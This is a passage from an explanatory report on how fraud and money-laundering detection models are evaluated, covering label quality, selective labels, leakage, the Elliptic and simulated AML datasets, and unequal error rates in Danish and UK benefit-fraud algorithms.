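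Bank of America and Merrill regularly checked samples of groups scoring below 20 to estimate how many would lead to a report if investigated. From at least April 2020, these checks showed that some of these groups would often lead to a report, sometimes more often than groups above the threshold. Nobody lowered the threshold until December 2023. Each event in a group that never reached 20 dropped out after 13 months. Merrill failed to report suspicious activity involving hundreds of millions of dollars.

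Investigators can't read everything, so a firm needs a cut-off, and a low rate of reports below it would on its own be a good reason to keep it. Merrill's samples pointed to a fault in the score itself. If 1,000 groups above a threshold lead to 100 reports and 1,000 groups below it would lead to 200, swapping the first set for the second would double the firm's reports and spare 100 innocent customers an investigation. With a better ranking, such a firm would miss fewer criminals and investigate fewer innocent people.

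The parent bank, Bank of America, has paid both for missing wrongdoing and for flagging innocent customers. During the pandemic it distributed unemployment benefits on prepaid cards. According to the CFPB's *Federal Regulators Fine Bank of America $225 Million*, it replaced reasonable investigations with a fraud filter, a simple set of flags that automatically froze accounts. The filter, which did not use a graph, harmed thousands of legitimate cardholders who needed the money.

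The penalties for missed crime have been larger. In October 2026 the U.S. Treasury announced more than $1.21 billion in penalties against Bank of America. In FinCEN's *Consent Order Imposing Civil Money Penalty* (2026), the bank admitted violating the Bank Secrecy Act, the main US law against money laundering, between 2018 and 2025. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), the US regulator of national banks, found that the bank knew for years that it wasn't passing potentially suspicious activity on to investigators, according to *OCC Hits Bank of America With Record $750 Million Penalty* (2026), an article on the news site Newsroom America. The law firm Willkie (2026) describes an OCC order against another bank, whose automated system "auto-closed a very high percentage of all ingested alerts", some of which needed a closer look.

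These sums don't measure the harm of each kind of error, since the 2026 penalties covered many failures besides thresholds, including poorly trained staff and weak audits. But they give a compliance department a reason to set its thresholds low. For most flagged customers, an analyst will read their file and close it. Where a flag automatically freezes an account, as with the benefit-card filter, a lower threshold means more people lose access to their money before anyone has looked at their case.

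## What counts as a confirmed fraud

The precision figures in the last section measure the share of a model's flags that match a record of who committed fraud, and those records differ. Assumpção and colleagues used clients whom a Brazilian bank had reported to the authorities, while Ahmad and Deodhar used accounts that an Indian investigation had confirmed as mules. Precision figures based on these two kinds of record can't be compared, even if both are 83%.

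### Six kinds of label

Suppose a bank's new model flags 1,000 accounts, and the bank checks them against six kinds of record, listed roughly from weakest to strongest. The numbers are invented.

| Label | What it establishes | Flags that match | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alert | An older system picked out the account too | 700 | 70% |
| Analyst's judgement | An employee read the file and found it suspicious | 300 | 30% |
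| SAR | The bank reported its suspicion to the authorities | 250 | 25% |
| Account closure | The bank ended the relationship | 100 | 10% |
| Administrative finding | A public body decided that the person broke a rule | 20 | 2% |
| Conviction | A court found the person guilty | 3 | 0.3% |

The model is the same in every row, and none of these figures is its true precision. The 70% only measures agreement with the older system, so it counts that system's false alarms as successes. The 0.3% is far too low because most guilty people never reach a court. *Tide* (Van den Beukel, Rožanec and Varbanescu, 2026) cites an estimate that anti-money-laundering work in the United States costs $4.8 billion to $8 billion a year and yields fewer than 700 convictions. Divided among all American banks, those convictions are far too few for any one bank to train a model on.

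Banks therefore often train models on SARs. Östman, Callisen and colleagues (2025) warn in *AMLGENTEX* that these reports often contain unverified or subjective suspicions. The project was run by the research centre AI Sweden with the banks Handelsbanken and Swedbank. The order in the table isn't strict. A bank may close an account because monitoring it costs too much, which is weaker evidence than a careful SAR. An administrative finding can also be based on a missing reply, as when HMRC ended child benefit for parents who didn't answer its letter.

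### People nobody investigated

Only investigated cases have an outcome, a problem researchers call selective labels. Developers usually count the rest as innocent. Ahmad and Deodhar did this, and point out that an undiscovered money mule ring is then "taught to the model as normal". Multerer and colleagues, one of whom works for the bank UBS, also consider the "not suspicious" labels the least reliable.

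Hidden fraud can make a model's measured precision too low and its measured recall too high. In the Indian test, the model flagged 405 accounts, including 337 of the 373 confirmed mules. Suppose the unlabelled accounts included another 100 mules and the model had flagged 30 of them. Its true precision would be 91% instead of 83%, because 30 of the 68 apparent false alarms would be correct. Its true recall would be 78% instead of 90%, because it would have missed 106 of 473 mules.

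Wrong confirmations instead make precision look higher than it is. If 30 of the 337 confirmed mules were innocent, the test would count those 30 mistakes as successes, and the true precision would be 76%.

### The loop in two districts

Selective labels do more damage when a model trained on them is used to choose whom to investigate next. Suppose a benefit office covers two districts, North and South, with the same amount of fraud. Last year it investigated more people in the North for some incidental reason, such as where its staff live, but chose them at random within each district.

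| | North | South |
|---|---|---|
| Claimants | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Real fraudsters | 200 | 200 |
| People investigated | 600 | 400 |
| Frauds found | 12 | 8 |
| Recorded fraud rate | 0.12% | 0.08% |
| Frauds per 100 investigations | 2 | 2 |

A model that counts uninvestigated claimants as innocent estimates that fraud is 50% more common in the North. If the office then divides its 1,000 investigations in proportion to recorded fraud, it again sends 600 to the North, finds 12 frauds there and 8 in the South, and never discovers its mistake. If it instead investigates the claimants with the highest scores, and scores differ only by district, all 1,000 investigations go to the North. After four such years, its records show 92 frauds in the North and 8 in the South.

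The office could avoid the mistake by comparing frauds per investigation, which are equal in the two districts. But this works only if it keeps investigating people in both districts and chooses them the same way. If it picked the most suspicious people first, the extra 200 cases in the North would be weaker, and the North would seem to have less fraud than it does.

In a graph, a "district" can be a group of connected accounts. Investigators who check the contacts of the money mules they catch keep adding labels around the fraud rings they already know. If the groups of accounts also differ in income or ethnicity, the mistakes affect some income or ethnic groups more than others.

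The strength of the feedback loop depends on where cases come from. Victims like Ada report payment fraud whatever the model's score, so a bank keeps receiving labels for fraud its model missed. Benefit and tax fraud rarely has a victim who notices, so the labels in those offices depend more on which cases staff choose to investigate.

### Traces of the investigation

Leakage occurs when a model uses data that an investigation produced, such as the lack of transactions in a frozen account. To prevent leakage, the model can use only facts that were available at the time of the prediction. Ahmad and Deodhar deleted the columns that most obviously broke this rule, including account status, freeze dates, the reason for the alert and the branch that raised it.

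Deleting columns doesn't remove traces from the payments, so each mule also had its own cut-off, the day before its investigation ended. When the software gathers an account's neighbourhood, it leaves out all payments after the cut-off, including those by neighbours. If Ben's investigation ended on 20 March, the model can use what Dan did up to 19 March. With a single cut-off in 2025, the model would have scored an account flagged in 2021 using four more years of payments.

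This method has gaps. Addresses and branches have no dates in the data, so they always pass the filter. An investigation can also leave traces before it ends. If the bank froze Ben's account on 3 March, the model would still receive 16 days of inactivity. A cut-off at the first alert or victim's report would be safer, if the bank recorded that date. Not every mule account becomes inactive before the cut-off. Ahmad and Deodhar plot the weekly activity of one mule, which was still moving money quickly at that point.

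Dates of this kind can also be wrong. Ahmad and Deodhar had to drop 149 confirmed mules because the cut-off date fell before the account opened.

### Bitcoin after a dark market closed

The best-known example of a model failing as conditions changed comes from data that the blockchain analytics company Elliptic published in 2019. The data represents 203,769 Bitcoin transactions as nodes, with edges showing the flow of money between them. Elliptic's investigators labelled 4,545 transactions illicit and 42,019 licit by linking them to known services, such as exchanges or ransomware operators. "Illicit" therefore describes the service behind a payment and isn't a finding about a person. *Extracting and Verifying Illicit Bitcoin Addresses from Underground Forum Discussions* (2026) notes that outsiders can't check these labels because they rest on proprietary intelligence.

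The other 77% of transactions have no label, and studies normally leave them out of the evaluation. A working system would have to score them too, so its precision could be very different.

*Anti-Money Laundering in Bitcoin* (2019), which introduced the data, divided it into 49 time steps, trained models on the first 34 and tested them on the last 15. A dark market closed at step 43, and every method did badly afterwards. The researchers retrained a random forest, a collection of decision trees, after every step with the correct labels, but even that model failed to catch new illicit transactions reliably.

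Maganti (2026), in *When Graph Structure Becomes a Liability*, attributes the near-total collapse in performance after the market's closure to the sudden rarity of illicit transactions. Their share of labelled transactions fell from 11.1% at step 42 to 1.8% at step 43 and 0.3% at step 46, while the features of transactions overall changed little. Rarity lowers precision, but Maganti reports a fall in recall, which doesn't depend on the number of illicit transactions. The share was also back at 11.8% by the last step, though Maganti describes the collapse as lasting for the whole period after the closure. More probably, the remaining criminals behaved differently from the market's users, but were so few that the change would hardly show in a comparison of all transactions.

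That was in 2017, and later work has cast doubt on how well the models did even before the closure. Maganti found that GraphSAGE, a graph neural network, reached an F1 of 0.689 when its training data contained nothing from the test period, while a random forest without a graph network reached 0.821. Maganti also reports that randomly shuffled links scored higher than the real ones, 0.380 to 0.290. But 0.290 is far below GraphSAGE's 0.689, so this comparison seems to come from a weaker set-up and is weak evidence about the better one.

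The random forest's score may be too high as well. *Revisiting Elliptic++ for Bitcoin Forensics* (Liang, Trimborn and van Giersbergen, 2026) cites an audit by other researchers, which found that most of the features supposedly about a single transaction are totals for the addresses involved. Elliptic had calculated these totals with data that included the test period, so a model could do well by recognising an address from its training data.

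Liang and colleagues tested an extension of the data that labels addresses instead of transactions. The usual test mixes addresses from all periods, but they trained on addresses that first appeared by step 34 and tested on later ones.

| Random forest on Bitcoin addresses | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Periods mixed | 92% | 79% | 0.846 |
| Trained on earlier addresses, tested on later ones | 38% | 20% | 0.257 |
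| The same, with features recalculated from data available at the time | 41% | 23% | 0.291 |

Nearly all of the loss came from respecting time order. The small gain in the last row is within the variation between runs. A logistic regression did about as well, with an F1 of 0.285. Liang and colleagues kept the models' default settings, so tuned models might do better. But about three in five of the addresses flagged in the last row had a licit label, and they warn that such results alone should not justify freezing anyone's funds.

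The graph may add little here. *Leakage Safe Graph Features for Interpretable Fraud Detection in Temporal Transaction Networks* (2026) calculated network features using only the links that existed at each time step and tested them from step 42 onwards. Liang and colleagues report that a random forest reached an average precision of 0.05 with these features alone, and 0.54 with the original features, whether or not the network features were added.

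### Simulated banks

In simulated data no labels are missing, because the program that creates the payments also determines which ones are laundering. *Realistic Synthetic Financial Transactions for Anti-Money Laundering Models* (Altman, Blanuša and colleagues, 2023) describes IBM's data, which comes from a simulated economy of people, companies and banks. A few of these agents earn money from crimes such as smuggling, and the program tags this money through later transfers. Such data is well suited to comparing models and to measuring how much laundering they miss, which isn't possible with real records.

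The labels, though, depend on where the money came from, not on whether the people in the transaction are guilty. A simulated crime boss can launder money by paying employees, so a wage payment may be labeled as laundering. By this standard, flagging Ben's payment for Cleo's scooter would probably count as correct.

Simulations also can't establish how precise a model would be at a real bank, because the developers choose how difficult the task is. Östman and colleagues adjusted their simulator, AMLgentex, until a decision tree had a "false positive rate" close to 98%, because published rates for rule-based systems run from 90% to 98%. Those figures must describe the share of alerts that are wrong, since no bank flags nine in ten customers. Van den Beukel and colleagues likewise made their patterns harder to detect if detectors found them too easily.

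A simulator is more useful for changing one condition at a time. In AMLgentex, all models did worse as Östman and colleagues removed labels, and the two best graph models were the most sensitive to the loss. When the simulated launderers switched to new patterns halfway through, models trained on the old patterns generally did worse. But the launderers don't learn from being caught, and the simulated banks all have similar customers.

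Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *TransXion*, argue that most simulators insert laundering from a few fixed templates, which makes detectors look more robust than they are. They instead started from real illicit networks and used software to edit them to evade a detector. They tested the same models on both their own data and three older simulations.

| Simulated data | F1, XGBoost (trees) | F1, PNA (graph neural network) |
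|---|---|---|
| AMLSim | 0.917 | 0.697 |
| IBM's data | 0.405 | 0.628 |
| SAML-D | 0.187 | 0.968 |
| TransXion | 0.238 | 0.487 |

The choice of simulation can reverse which kind of model performs better. To isolate the effect of the templates, Chen and colleagues edited only the laundering in IBM's data, and the average precision of another graph model fell from 0.64 to 0.51. This supports their point about templates but doesn't show that TransXion is more realistic, because laundering that software has optimised against a detector can be harder to find than real laundering.

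### When the authority learns from the banks' flags

Most tests on simulated data give one model every bank's payments. In *Evaluating fraud detection algorithms in a decentralized scenario* (Gige, Buschmann Alsbirk and Coscia, 2026), each of six simulated banks instead trained its own model on its own payments and sent only the flagged ones to an authority. The authority then trained a second model on those flagged payments, so selective labels were part of the design.

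When both stages used FraudGT, a complex graph model, the F1 score fell from 0.71 to 0.56 on IBM data with more laundering and from 0.32 to 0.12 on data with less. FraudGT flagged no payments at the largest bank. At the other five, it missed about 20% to 30% of the laundering in the dataset with more laundering, and the authority could not catch laundering payments that no bank had passed on to it.

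When the authority used a simpler graph model, the F1 rose to 0.85 and 0.49, above the scores with all the data in one place. But this setup's recall in the first dataset was 92%, which seems too high given what the banks had missed, so the test probably counted only laundering that had reached the authority. Across all payments, the best two-stage system had an F1 of 0.36, slightly below the 0.39 of a single model with all the data. Gige and colleagues conclude that banks and authorities should coordinate their choice of models. This seems right, since using FraudGT at both stages gave an F1 of only 0.13 across all payments.

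### Random audits and unlabelled cases

The most direct way to repair selective labels is to investigate some people at random, whatever their score. This measures how much fraud there is and how much the model misses, and it keeps the office investigating in the South. The main drawback is that finding rare fraud takes many investigations. If one account in 1,000 belongs to a mule, 10,000 random checks will find about ten mules, though chance could make that five or eighteen, and investigators will have read the files of nearly 10,000 innocent people.

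If the benefit office ran 100 random investigations a year in each district, it would find about two frauds per district, and in roughly one year out of eight it would find none in the South. It would need several years of results to compare the districts. If its targeted investigations found fraud 10% of the time, moving 200 of them to random checks would also mean finding 16 fewer frauds that year.

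An office can reduce these burdens by selecting high scorers more often and weighting the results to correct for it. If it checks one in a hundred low scorers at random, each fraud it finds among them counts as about a hundred in the estimate. The check should also be unintrusive, such as reading a file.

Ahmad and Deodhar suggest a cheaper fix, positive-unlabelled learning, which treats people without a label as a mixture of innocent people and undiscovered fraudsters. In its simplest form, the developer estimates the share of fraudsters who have a label and divides the model's output by that share. If investigators catch half of all mules, an account with a 20% chance of being a *labelled* mule has a 40% chance of being a mule.

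The method assumes that the labelled fraudsters are a random sample of all fraudsters, which is rarely true. The benefit office caught 20 of 400 fraudsters, or 5%. Dividing the recorded rates by 5% gives 2.4% for the North and 1.6% for the South, which preserves the false gap between them. The office actually caught 6% of fraudsters in the North and 4% in the South, and dividing by those shares gives 2% for both. The office can't work out these shares from its existing labels. The surest way to estimate them is to investigate a random sample of people in each district.

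## Whether mistakes fall more heavily on some groups

The invented benefit office in the last section recorded more fraud in the North only because it investigated more people there. If most Northerners were immigrants, a model trained on those records would send investigators mainly to immigrants. Real cases are harder to judge, partly because different ways of comparing groups can give opposite answers about the same system.

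### Three comparisons

The simplest way to compare groups is by flag rate, the share of each group's members that the system flags. Anyone with the list of flags and the size of each group can calculate it, without knowing who committed fraud. Researchers call equal flag rates statistical parity or demographic parity.

The other two comparisons use the false-alarm rate, which is the chance that an honest person is flagged, and precision, which matters to the analyst who reads the file. If precision differs between groups, the same flag is stronger evidence against some people than against others.

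Suppose 4% of people in group A and 1% of people in group B commit fraud. A model has a recall of 80% and a false-alarm rate of 2% in both groups.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| People | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Fraudsters | 400 | 100 |
| Fraudsters flagged | 320 | 80 |
| Innocent people flagged | 192 | 198 |
| Flag rate | 5.1% | 2.8% |
| False-alarm rate | 2% | 2% |
| Precision | 63% | 29% |

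An honest person is equally likely to be flagged in either group. But the model flags people in group A almost twice as often as people in group B, and seven in ten of its flags in group B are wrong.

The office could equalise the flag rates by flagging 512 people in group B as well. That group has only 100 fraudsters, so at least 412 of those flagged would be innocent, and the false-alarm rate there would rise to 4.2% or more. The office could instead flag only 278 people in group A, but it would miss at least 122 of that group's 400 fraudsters. It could equalise precision at 63% by allowing only 48 false alarms in group B, but an honest person in group A would then be four times as likely to be flagged as an honest person in group B.

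The conflict follows from the earlier formula, in which the number of correct flags per wrong flag is the odds of fraud multiplied by recall ÷ false-alarm rate. The odds are 1 to 24 in group A and 1 to 99 in group B, so equal precision requires recall ÷ false-alarm rate to be about four times as high in group B. If the false-alarm rates are also equal, recall must be about four times as high, for example 82% in group B and 20% in group A. To have both equal precision and equal false-alarm rates, the office would have to miss most of group A's fraudsters. The conflict disappears if the groups have the same prevalence or if the model never flags an innocent person.

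An authority can defend unequal flag rates by arguing that some groups commit more fraud than others. To support that argument, it must know how much fraud each group commits, and records from past investigations may not show this.

### How a network can separate groups

Connected people tend to be alike, so a model that uses neighbours' data can treat two groups differently even if its data has no column for nationality, religion or income.

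The invented formula from the section on neighbours, score = sigmoid(2 × own feature + 4 × flagged share of neighbours − 3), with its threshold of 0.3, can flag a customer in one community but not a customer in another for the same conduct. The own feature is the share of incoming money that leaves within a day. Families with little money often have to spend their wages at once or send part of them to relatives, so this share might be 0.9 for many honest customers in both communities. In the first community, 5% of a typical customer's contacts have flags, and she scores 0.27. The bank has investigated twice as many people in the second community, and 10% of a typical customer's contacts there have flags, so she scores 0.31 and gets a flag.

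### Country and activity in simulated payments

Banks also use personal data openly. Under international guidance on money laundering, they should consider where customers live and whether an account is new. Multerer and colleagues point out that international students often have new accounts and receive money from abroad, so they can be flagged more often without any sign of crime.

Multerer and colleagues, from the Swiss research institute IDSIA and the bank UBS, measured how much three models relied on a customer's country. They used IBM's simulated data, which has about five million payments over 18 days, 0.1% of them laundering. The data had no customer files, so they derived a country for each account from the name of its bank or, if that didn't work, from the currency the bank used most. They also calculated an activity score from the number and total value of each account's payments.

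The researchers then asked how often a model would flag the payments if the senders lived in a different country. Changing the country has a direct effect if the model reacts to the country itself, and an indirect effect if the country influences how actively people use their accounts and the model reacts to that activity. To measure the direct effect, the researchers changed the country but kept activity at the level expected of an American sender. They then also changed activity to the level expected in the new country, and the further change in flags was the indirect effect. They regard a direct effect as generally unfair, but think an indirect one may be acceptable.

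The table gives results for 21 countries compared with the United States. An effect of +0.5 means that the model flags 50% more payments.

| Model | F1 without country and activity | F1 with them | Direct effect, median | Direct effect, range | Indirect effect, median |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| XGBoost (trees) | 0.15 | 0.19 | −0.01 | −0.53 to +0.43 | +0.51 |
| GIN (graph neural network) | 0.20 | 0.42 | −0.14 | −0.79 to +5.90 | −0.14 |
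| PNA (graph neural network) | 0.56 | 0.58 | +0.09 | −0.14 to +0.46 | −0.15 |

GIN gained most from the new data and depended most directly on country. Its median effect is small only because large increases for some countries and large decreases for others balance out. The effect of +5.90 belongs to the simulated country with the most laundering, 0.45% of payments against 0.10% for the United States. GIN had apparently learned that country's higher prevalence and applied it to every sender there, most of whom were honest. Prevalence doesn't explain everything, though, because a country with an average share of laundering had a direct effect of +1.71. (The country names in the data are only illustrative, so these results don't describe real countries.)

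XGBoost hardly used the sender's country, but it flagged senders from a typical foreign country about 50% more often because of their activity. People can reasonably disagree about whether this is fair. A bank has good reasons to look at activity, but customers may be active or inactive for reasons unrelated to crime, such as the cost of transfers.

Multerer and colleagues interpret the results as a trade-off between accuracy and fairness, because the model whose accuracy improved most was also the least fair. Three models tested on one simulated dataset are weak evidence for a general rule, and the most accurate model, PNA, barely used the country. Its F1 was 0.56 without the new data and rose by only 0.02 with it. On this evidence, a bank with a strong model would find it hard to argue that it needs to know customers' countries to catch launderers.

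Setting every sender's country to the United States changed whether a payment was flagged for only 0.14% to 0.21% of payments, depending on the model. These small shares may still matter, because laundering made up only 0.1% of payments and the models therefore flagged few.

The test also left the links between accounts unchanged, although a customer who lived in another country would probably deal with different people. If neighbours' data reveals where a customer lives, a graph model can use that information even when it depends little on the country column directly.

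### Deleting the sensitive column

The obvious remedy is to remove nationality or religion from the data. Neo, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Fair Graph Anomaly Detection*, tested this approach and several more complex ones on 9,892 Reddit users and 47,712 Twitter users. The methods had to find people who shared more links to misinformation sites than to real news, and the two groups compared were left-leaning and right-leaning users. The study tested graph methods, but not on fraud.

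Neo and colleagues tested four detectors that look for unusual users without labeled examples. The strongest on Reddit, VGOD, had an area under the ROC curve of 0.72, and its recall differed by 47 percentage points between left-leaning and right-leaning users. After they deleted political leaning from the data, both figures stayed about the same. Two other detectors also hardly changed. The likely reason is that political leaning also shows in what people post and whom they interact with. Only the fourth detector, CoLA, became much more even, but it ranked users worse than chance.

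The elaborate remedies did little better. FairWalk, which changes how a model explores the network so that it visits the smaller group more often, narrowed the gaps but lowered the area under the ROC curve of a detector called DOMINANT from 0.61 to 0.52, close to random guessing. EDITS, which adds and removes links to make the two groups' data more alike, made three of the four detectors more accurate on the Twitter data but also less fair. On Reddit it needed to add so many links, about 97 million, that the computer ran out of memory. Adding a penalty for unfairness during training mostly made the detectors fairer but less accurate.

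These results depend heavily on the measure used. Neo and colleagues report gaps in flag rates and recall, neither of which shows how many innocent users a detector flagged in each group. Political leaning and misinformation had a correlation of 0.80 in their Reddit data. Given the sizes of the groups, a perfect detector would have flagged one political group about 80 percentage points more often than the other, making it extremely unfair by the flag-rate measure.

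The label is also not independent of the group, because Neo and colleagues assigned both from the links that users shared, using lists of news sites with 777 right-leaning and 142 left-leaning domains. Some of the correlation between label and group may come from how other researchers compiled those lists.

### A method that removes the group's traces

Chang, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing Fairness in Unsupervised Graph Anomaly Detection through Disentanglement*, tried to remove both the column that records a person's group and the traces of the group in the rest of the data. Their method, DEFEND, first trains a graph neural network to describe each person with two sets of numbers. One set should contain all the information that helps predict the person's group, and the other should contain none. During training, a second model is trained to detect whether the two sets in a pair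 belong to the same person, and the network is trained to prevent it from doing so.

DEFEND then tries to rebuild each person's data from the set without group information, and treats people whose data it rebuilds badly as anomalies. It ignores the links at this stage because they may also reflect the group. It also penalizes correlation between the rebuilding errors and the predicted group.

Chang and colleagues used the Reddit and Twitter data and a set of credit customers. In the credit data, the groups were based on age and the task was to find people who failed to pay. The table compares DEFEND with VGOD. Random scoring gives an average precision equal to the share of anomalies in the data.

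| Data and method | Area under ROC curve | Average precision | Average precision of random scoring | Gap in flag rates | Gap in recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reddit, VGOD | 0.72 | 0.39 | 0.14 | 42 points | 47 points |
| Reddit, DEFEND | 0.61 | 0.16 | 0.14 | 1 point | 1 point |
| Twitter, VGOD | 0.74 | 0.16 | 0.07 | 13 points | 11 points |
| Twitter, DEFEND | 0.76 | 0.12 | 0.07 | 1 point | 1 point |
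| Credit, VGOD | 0.55 | 0.26 | 0.22 | 18 points | 14 points |
| Credit, DEFEND | 0.55 | 0.24 | 0.22 | 2 points | 2 points |

DEFEND almost closed the gaps between groups on all three datasets. On Twitter it did so with a modest loss in detection performance, and its area under the ROC curve was slightly larger than VGOD's. On Reddit and the credit data, its average precision was barely above that of random scoring. Flagging people at random also treats groups evenly, so small gaps are impressive only when the detector is good at finding anomalies.

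A bank with confirmed cases to learn from would start with much stronger models than these. But it would still face the problem that information about a group can be spread across many columns and links, some of which also help catch fraudsters.

### Denmark: known inputs, unknown outcomes

Outsiders know something about the data that Denmark's benefit models use but very little about whom the models flag. Udbetaling Danmark, the public authority that pays out benefits, used up to 60 algorithms in 2019 for fraud detection and other purposes. Amnesty International's *Coded Injustice* (2024) describes four of them, based on redacted documents and interviews with officials. At least three of the four use facts about the people around a claimant, though none is a graph neural network.

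| Model | What it looks for | Kind of model | Known inputs about other people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Really Single | Undeclared partners | Isolation forest, an anomaly detector | Whom the claimant has lived with |
| Model Abroad | People who have moved abroad | Supervised: naive Bayes and random forest | Unknown spouse |
| Fictitious Employment | False maternity claims | Supervised: naive Bayes | Whether relatives own or run the employer |
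| Unusual Sickness Absence | Odd patterns of sick leave | Clustering, without labels | Redacted |

An isolation forest repeatedly splits people at random by their characteristics, such as income or the size of their home, until each person is alone. The model flags people who are isolated after few splits, because they are unusual. Danish officials told Amnesty that they regard a home with far too many residents for its size as a sign of fraud. A 2022 study of older people in Denmark, by Anika Liversage and Mikkel Rytter, found that 3% of the ethnic majority lived in extended families, compared with 22% of those from Turkey and 41% of those from Pakistan. A rule that flagged everyone living in an extended family would flag older people from Pakistan almost 14 times as often as older people from the ethnic majority.

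Really Single combines many inputs and doesn't apply a rule like that, so the household figures show how it could fall more heavily on minorities but not whether it does. The authority reported that 54% of the cases its control unit opened from the model in 2023 were legitimate, which means a precision of 46% among opened cases. That figure covers everyone together, so precision could differ greatly between groups in either direction.

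Amnesty also interviewed a pensioner whose wife lives in a nursing home because of her disability. Because the couple lived at two addresses, the municipality required him to sign a letter confirming that, after 46 years of marriage, they didn't intend to separate. His account doesn't establish that a model picked his case, but it illustrates how correct data about a household can lead to a mistaken suspicion.

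The evidence about Model Abroad is stronger because citizenship is one of its inputs. The model estimates the strength of a person's ties to other countries, and the authority prioritizes people with medium or strong ties outside the European Economic Area. Nationality therefore helps determine whom the authority investigates, as it did in the Dutch childcare benefits scandal. Amnesty considers this direct discrimination.

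The authority replied that citizenship carries little weight and is, on its own, only a weak tie to a country. It said a person must also have little or no attachment to Denmark before the model selects them. It rejected the finding that its models have built-in discriminatory structures, and stressed that a caseworker reviews every case before any action. Amnesty answered that using such data is discriminatory whatever its weight.

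The two sides are partly arguing about different things. Giving nationality a low weight is a good defence if the only question is how many honest people get flagged, provided that the authority can show the resulting rates. But the rates don't matter if it is wrong to count a person's nationality against them at all.

In an interview, an official also defended the use of foreign ties by saying that Danes were slightly less likely than foreigners to move abroad when they retired. A slight difference in how often the two groups move abroad would justify only a slight difference in how often they are flagged. The authority had checked whether strong foreign ties were associated with earlier fraud or control cases. But if investigators had previously paid more attention to foreigners, this check would have shown a link even if foreigners committed no more fraud than Danes.

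Fictitious Employment's developers trained it on 25 to 30 known cases, all from 2016. If 20% of all such fraudsters shared some characteristic, such as a low salary, a sample of 25 could by chance include anywhere from two to nine people with it (8% to 36%). So a few cases could easily make the model treat membership in a group as a sign of fraud.

Amnesty asked for the data it needed to calculate rates by group. The authority refused, saying that it didn't hold the demographic data and that it continually overwrote its lists of high-risk cases. Not storing such data protects claimants' privacy but prevents anyone, including the authority, from checking the models for discrimination. Amnesty suggested that the authority keep totals for each group, which would allow the check without a permanent list of suspects.

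### Britain: rates for some groups

The UK's Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) has published comparisons of the kind that Denmark lacks. They concern advances, which people can request while waiting for their first payment of Universal Credit, the main British benefit for working-age people. DWP's official record of the tool, *Universal Credit Advances Model*, describes it as a supervised machine-learning classifier and doesn't mention a graph.

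Computer Weekly's *DWP ‘fairness analysis’ reveals bias in AI fraud detection system* reported on an earlier internal analysis that the Department for Work and Pensions released to the Public Law Project under freedom of information rules. The analysis found statistically significant disparities related to age, disability, marital status and nationality. The department said it had no immediate concerns about unfair treatment. These disparities are evidence of unequal results, but they aren't enough to show how many honest claimants the model wrongly flagged.

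A later assessment, DWP's *Universal Credit Advances Model* (2025), also compares flag rates with what happened to the flagged requests. It covers requests from April 2024 to March 2025 and counts a flag as correct if a member of staff then refused the advance. Staff don't know which requests the model flagged, and the department mixes in randomly chosen ones, so they can't simply defer to the score.

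The department divides each group's rate by the largest group's rate and calls a difference notable if the ratio is below 0.80 or above 1.25. By this rule, flag rates of 3% and 4% differ notably, but rates of 3% and 3.6% don't.

| Group | Flag rate | Share of flags that staff upheld |
|---|---|---|
| Aged 16–24 and 25–34, compared with 35–44 | Higher | Higher |
| Some other ages, compared with 35–44 | Higher | Lower |
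| Non-UK nationals, compared with UK nationals | Higher | Equivalent |

The department considers it a good sign when a group with a higher flag rate also has a higher share of flags upheld, because the model then flags more people where it finds more fraud. But honest people in that group can still be worse off. Suppose the model flags 4% of young claimants and 2% of older ones, and staff uphold 50% and 40% of these flags. The model would then wrongly flag about 2% of the young claimants and 1.2% of the older ones.

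The results for non-UK nationals show how the measures can conflict. The model's precision was the same for them as for everyone else, but it flagged them more often, so a larger share of them must have been wrongly flagged. The same is true of the ages at which the model flagged more people and a smaller share of its flags were correct, and there the model does poorly on every measure. The department acknowledged that the model wasn't working as well as expected for these ages and decided to retrain it.

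This is evidence of unequal errors, with two qualifications. First, the department points out that fraudsters lie about their circumstances, so some "non-UK nationals" may be criminals using invented details. The errors would still fall on the honest people those criminals imitate. Second, when staff wrongly refuse an honest claimant the model flagged, the flag counts as correct, so if staff are harsher towards one group, the model looks more precise for that group than it is.

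The department found minimal concerns of discrimination overall and kept the model in use, partly because the harm appeared small. Honest claimants whose requests staff approved after a flag typically waited one day longer than those who weren't flagged, though that figure leaves out anyone whom staff wrongly refused. Another reason was that the model is about three times as good as random selection at finding high-risk requests. Its precision still depends on how common those requests are. If 2% of all requests are high-risk, about 6% of the flagged ones would be, and if 20% are, about 60% would be.

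Age was the only legally protected characteristic that the department tested. Fewer than the required 70% of flagged claimants had answered its optional questions about matters such as ethnicity. It also looked at nationality, reported illness and whether people claimed as a couple, but said that these can't stand in for any protected characteristic. *Secretive DWP Welfare Algorithms Put Millions’ Rights at Risk*, by the campaign group Big Brother Watch, argues that they serve as proxies for ethnicity, disability and marital status. Reported illness clearly tells us something about disability, even if the two aren't identical. The lack of figures on ethnicity is a reason for uncertainty about the model and doesn't count in its favour.

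The IMA, a watchdog for the rights of EU citizens in Britain, also looked into possible discrimination by nationality in the processing of advances. It sought assurances from the department and took no further action, according to its *DWP’s fraud investigations, risk reviews and suspensions of Universal Credit* (2026). The model was still in use in April 2026, when Trendall's *What is the cost of DWP’s UC anti-fraud algorithm?* (2026) quoted the chair of Parliament's Public Accounts Committee calling for more openness about such tools.

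### Choosing whose benefits to review

In November 2026 the department was testing a model for a larger task, identifying existing Universal Credit claims for review (IBTimes UK, *DWP Tests AI To Select Universal Credit Reviews*, 2026). The department said staff would make all decisions. The reviews are part of Targeted Case Review, a programme that checks whether people receive the right amount. In *Fraud and Fair Process in Benefits Administration* (2026), the first empirical study of the programme, Bennett, Meers and Tomlinson trace its rapid growth since 2022 and expect it to reach millions of claimants.

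Automation already helped choose cases before this test. The Child Poverty Action Group's *DWP's Targeted Case Review* explains that the department matches data to select claims and uses sensitive information, which could include health or racial origin. It also cites the department's estimate that about 30% of reviews will find something incorrect, which can be an honest mistake. Big Brother Watch expects more than two million people to undergo a review by the end of the decade. If the 30% estimate holds, about 1.4 million of them will have had to produce documents for a correct claim.

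At that scale, even a moderate difference between groups would affect many people. If one group made up 20% of claimants with correct claims but 30% of those whom the department reviews needlessly, about 420,000 of its members would go through a needless review, compared with 280,000 if its share of needless reviews were also 20%.

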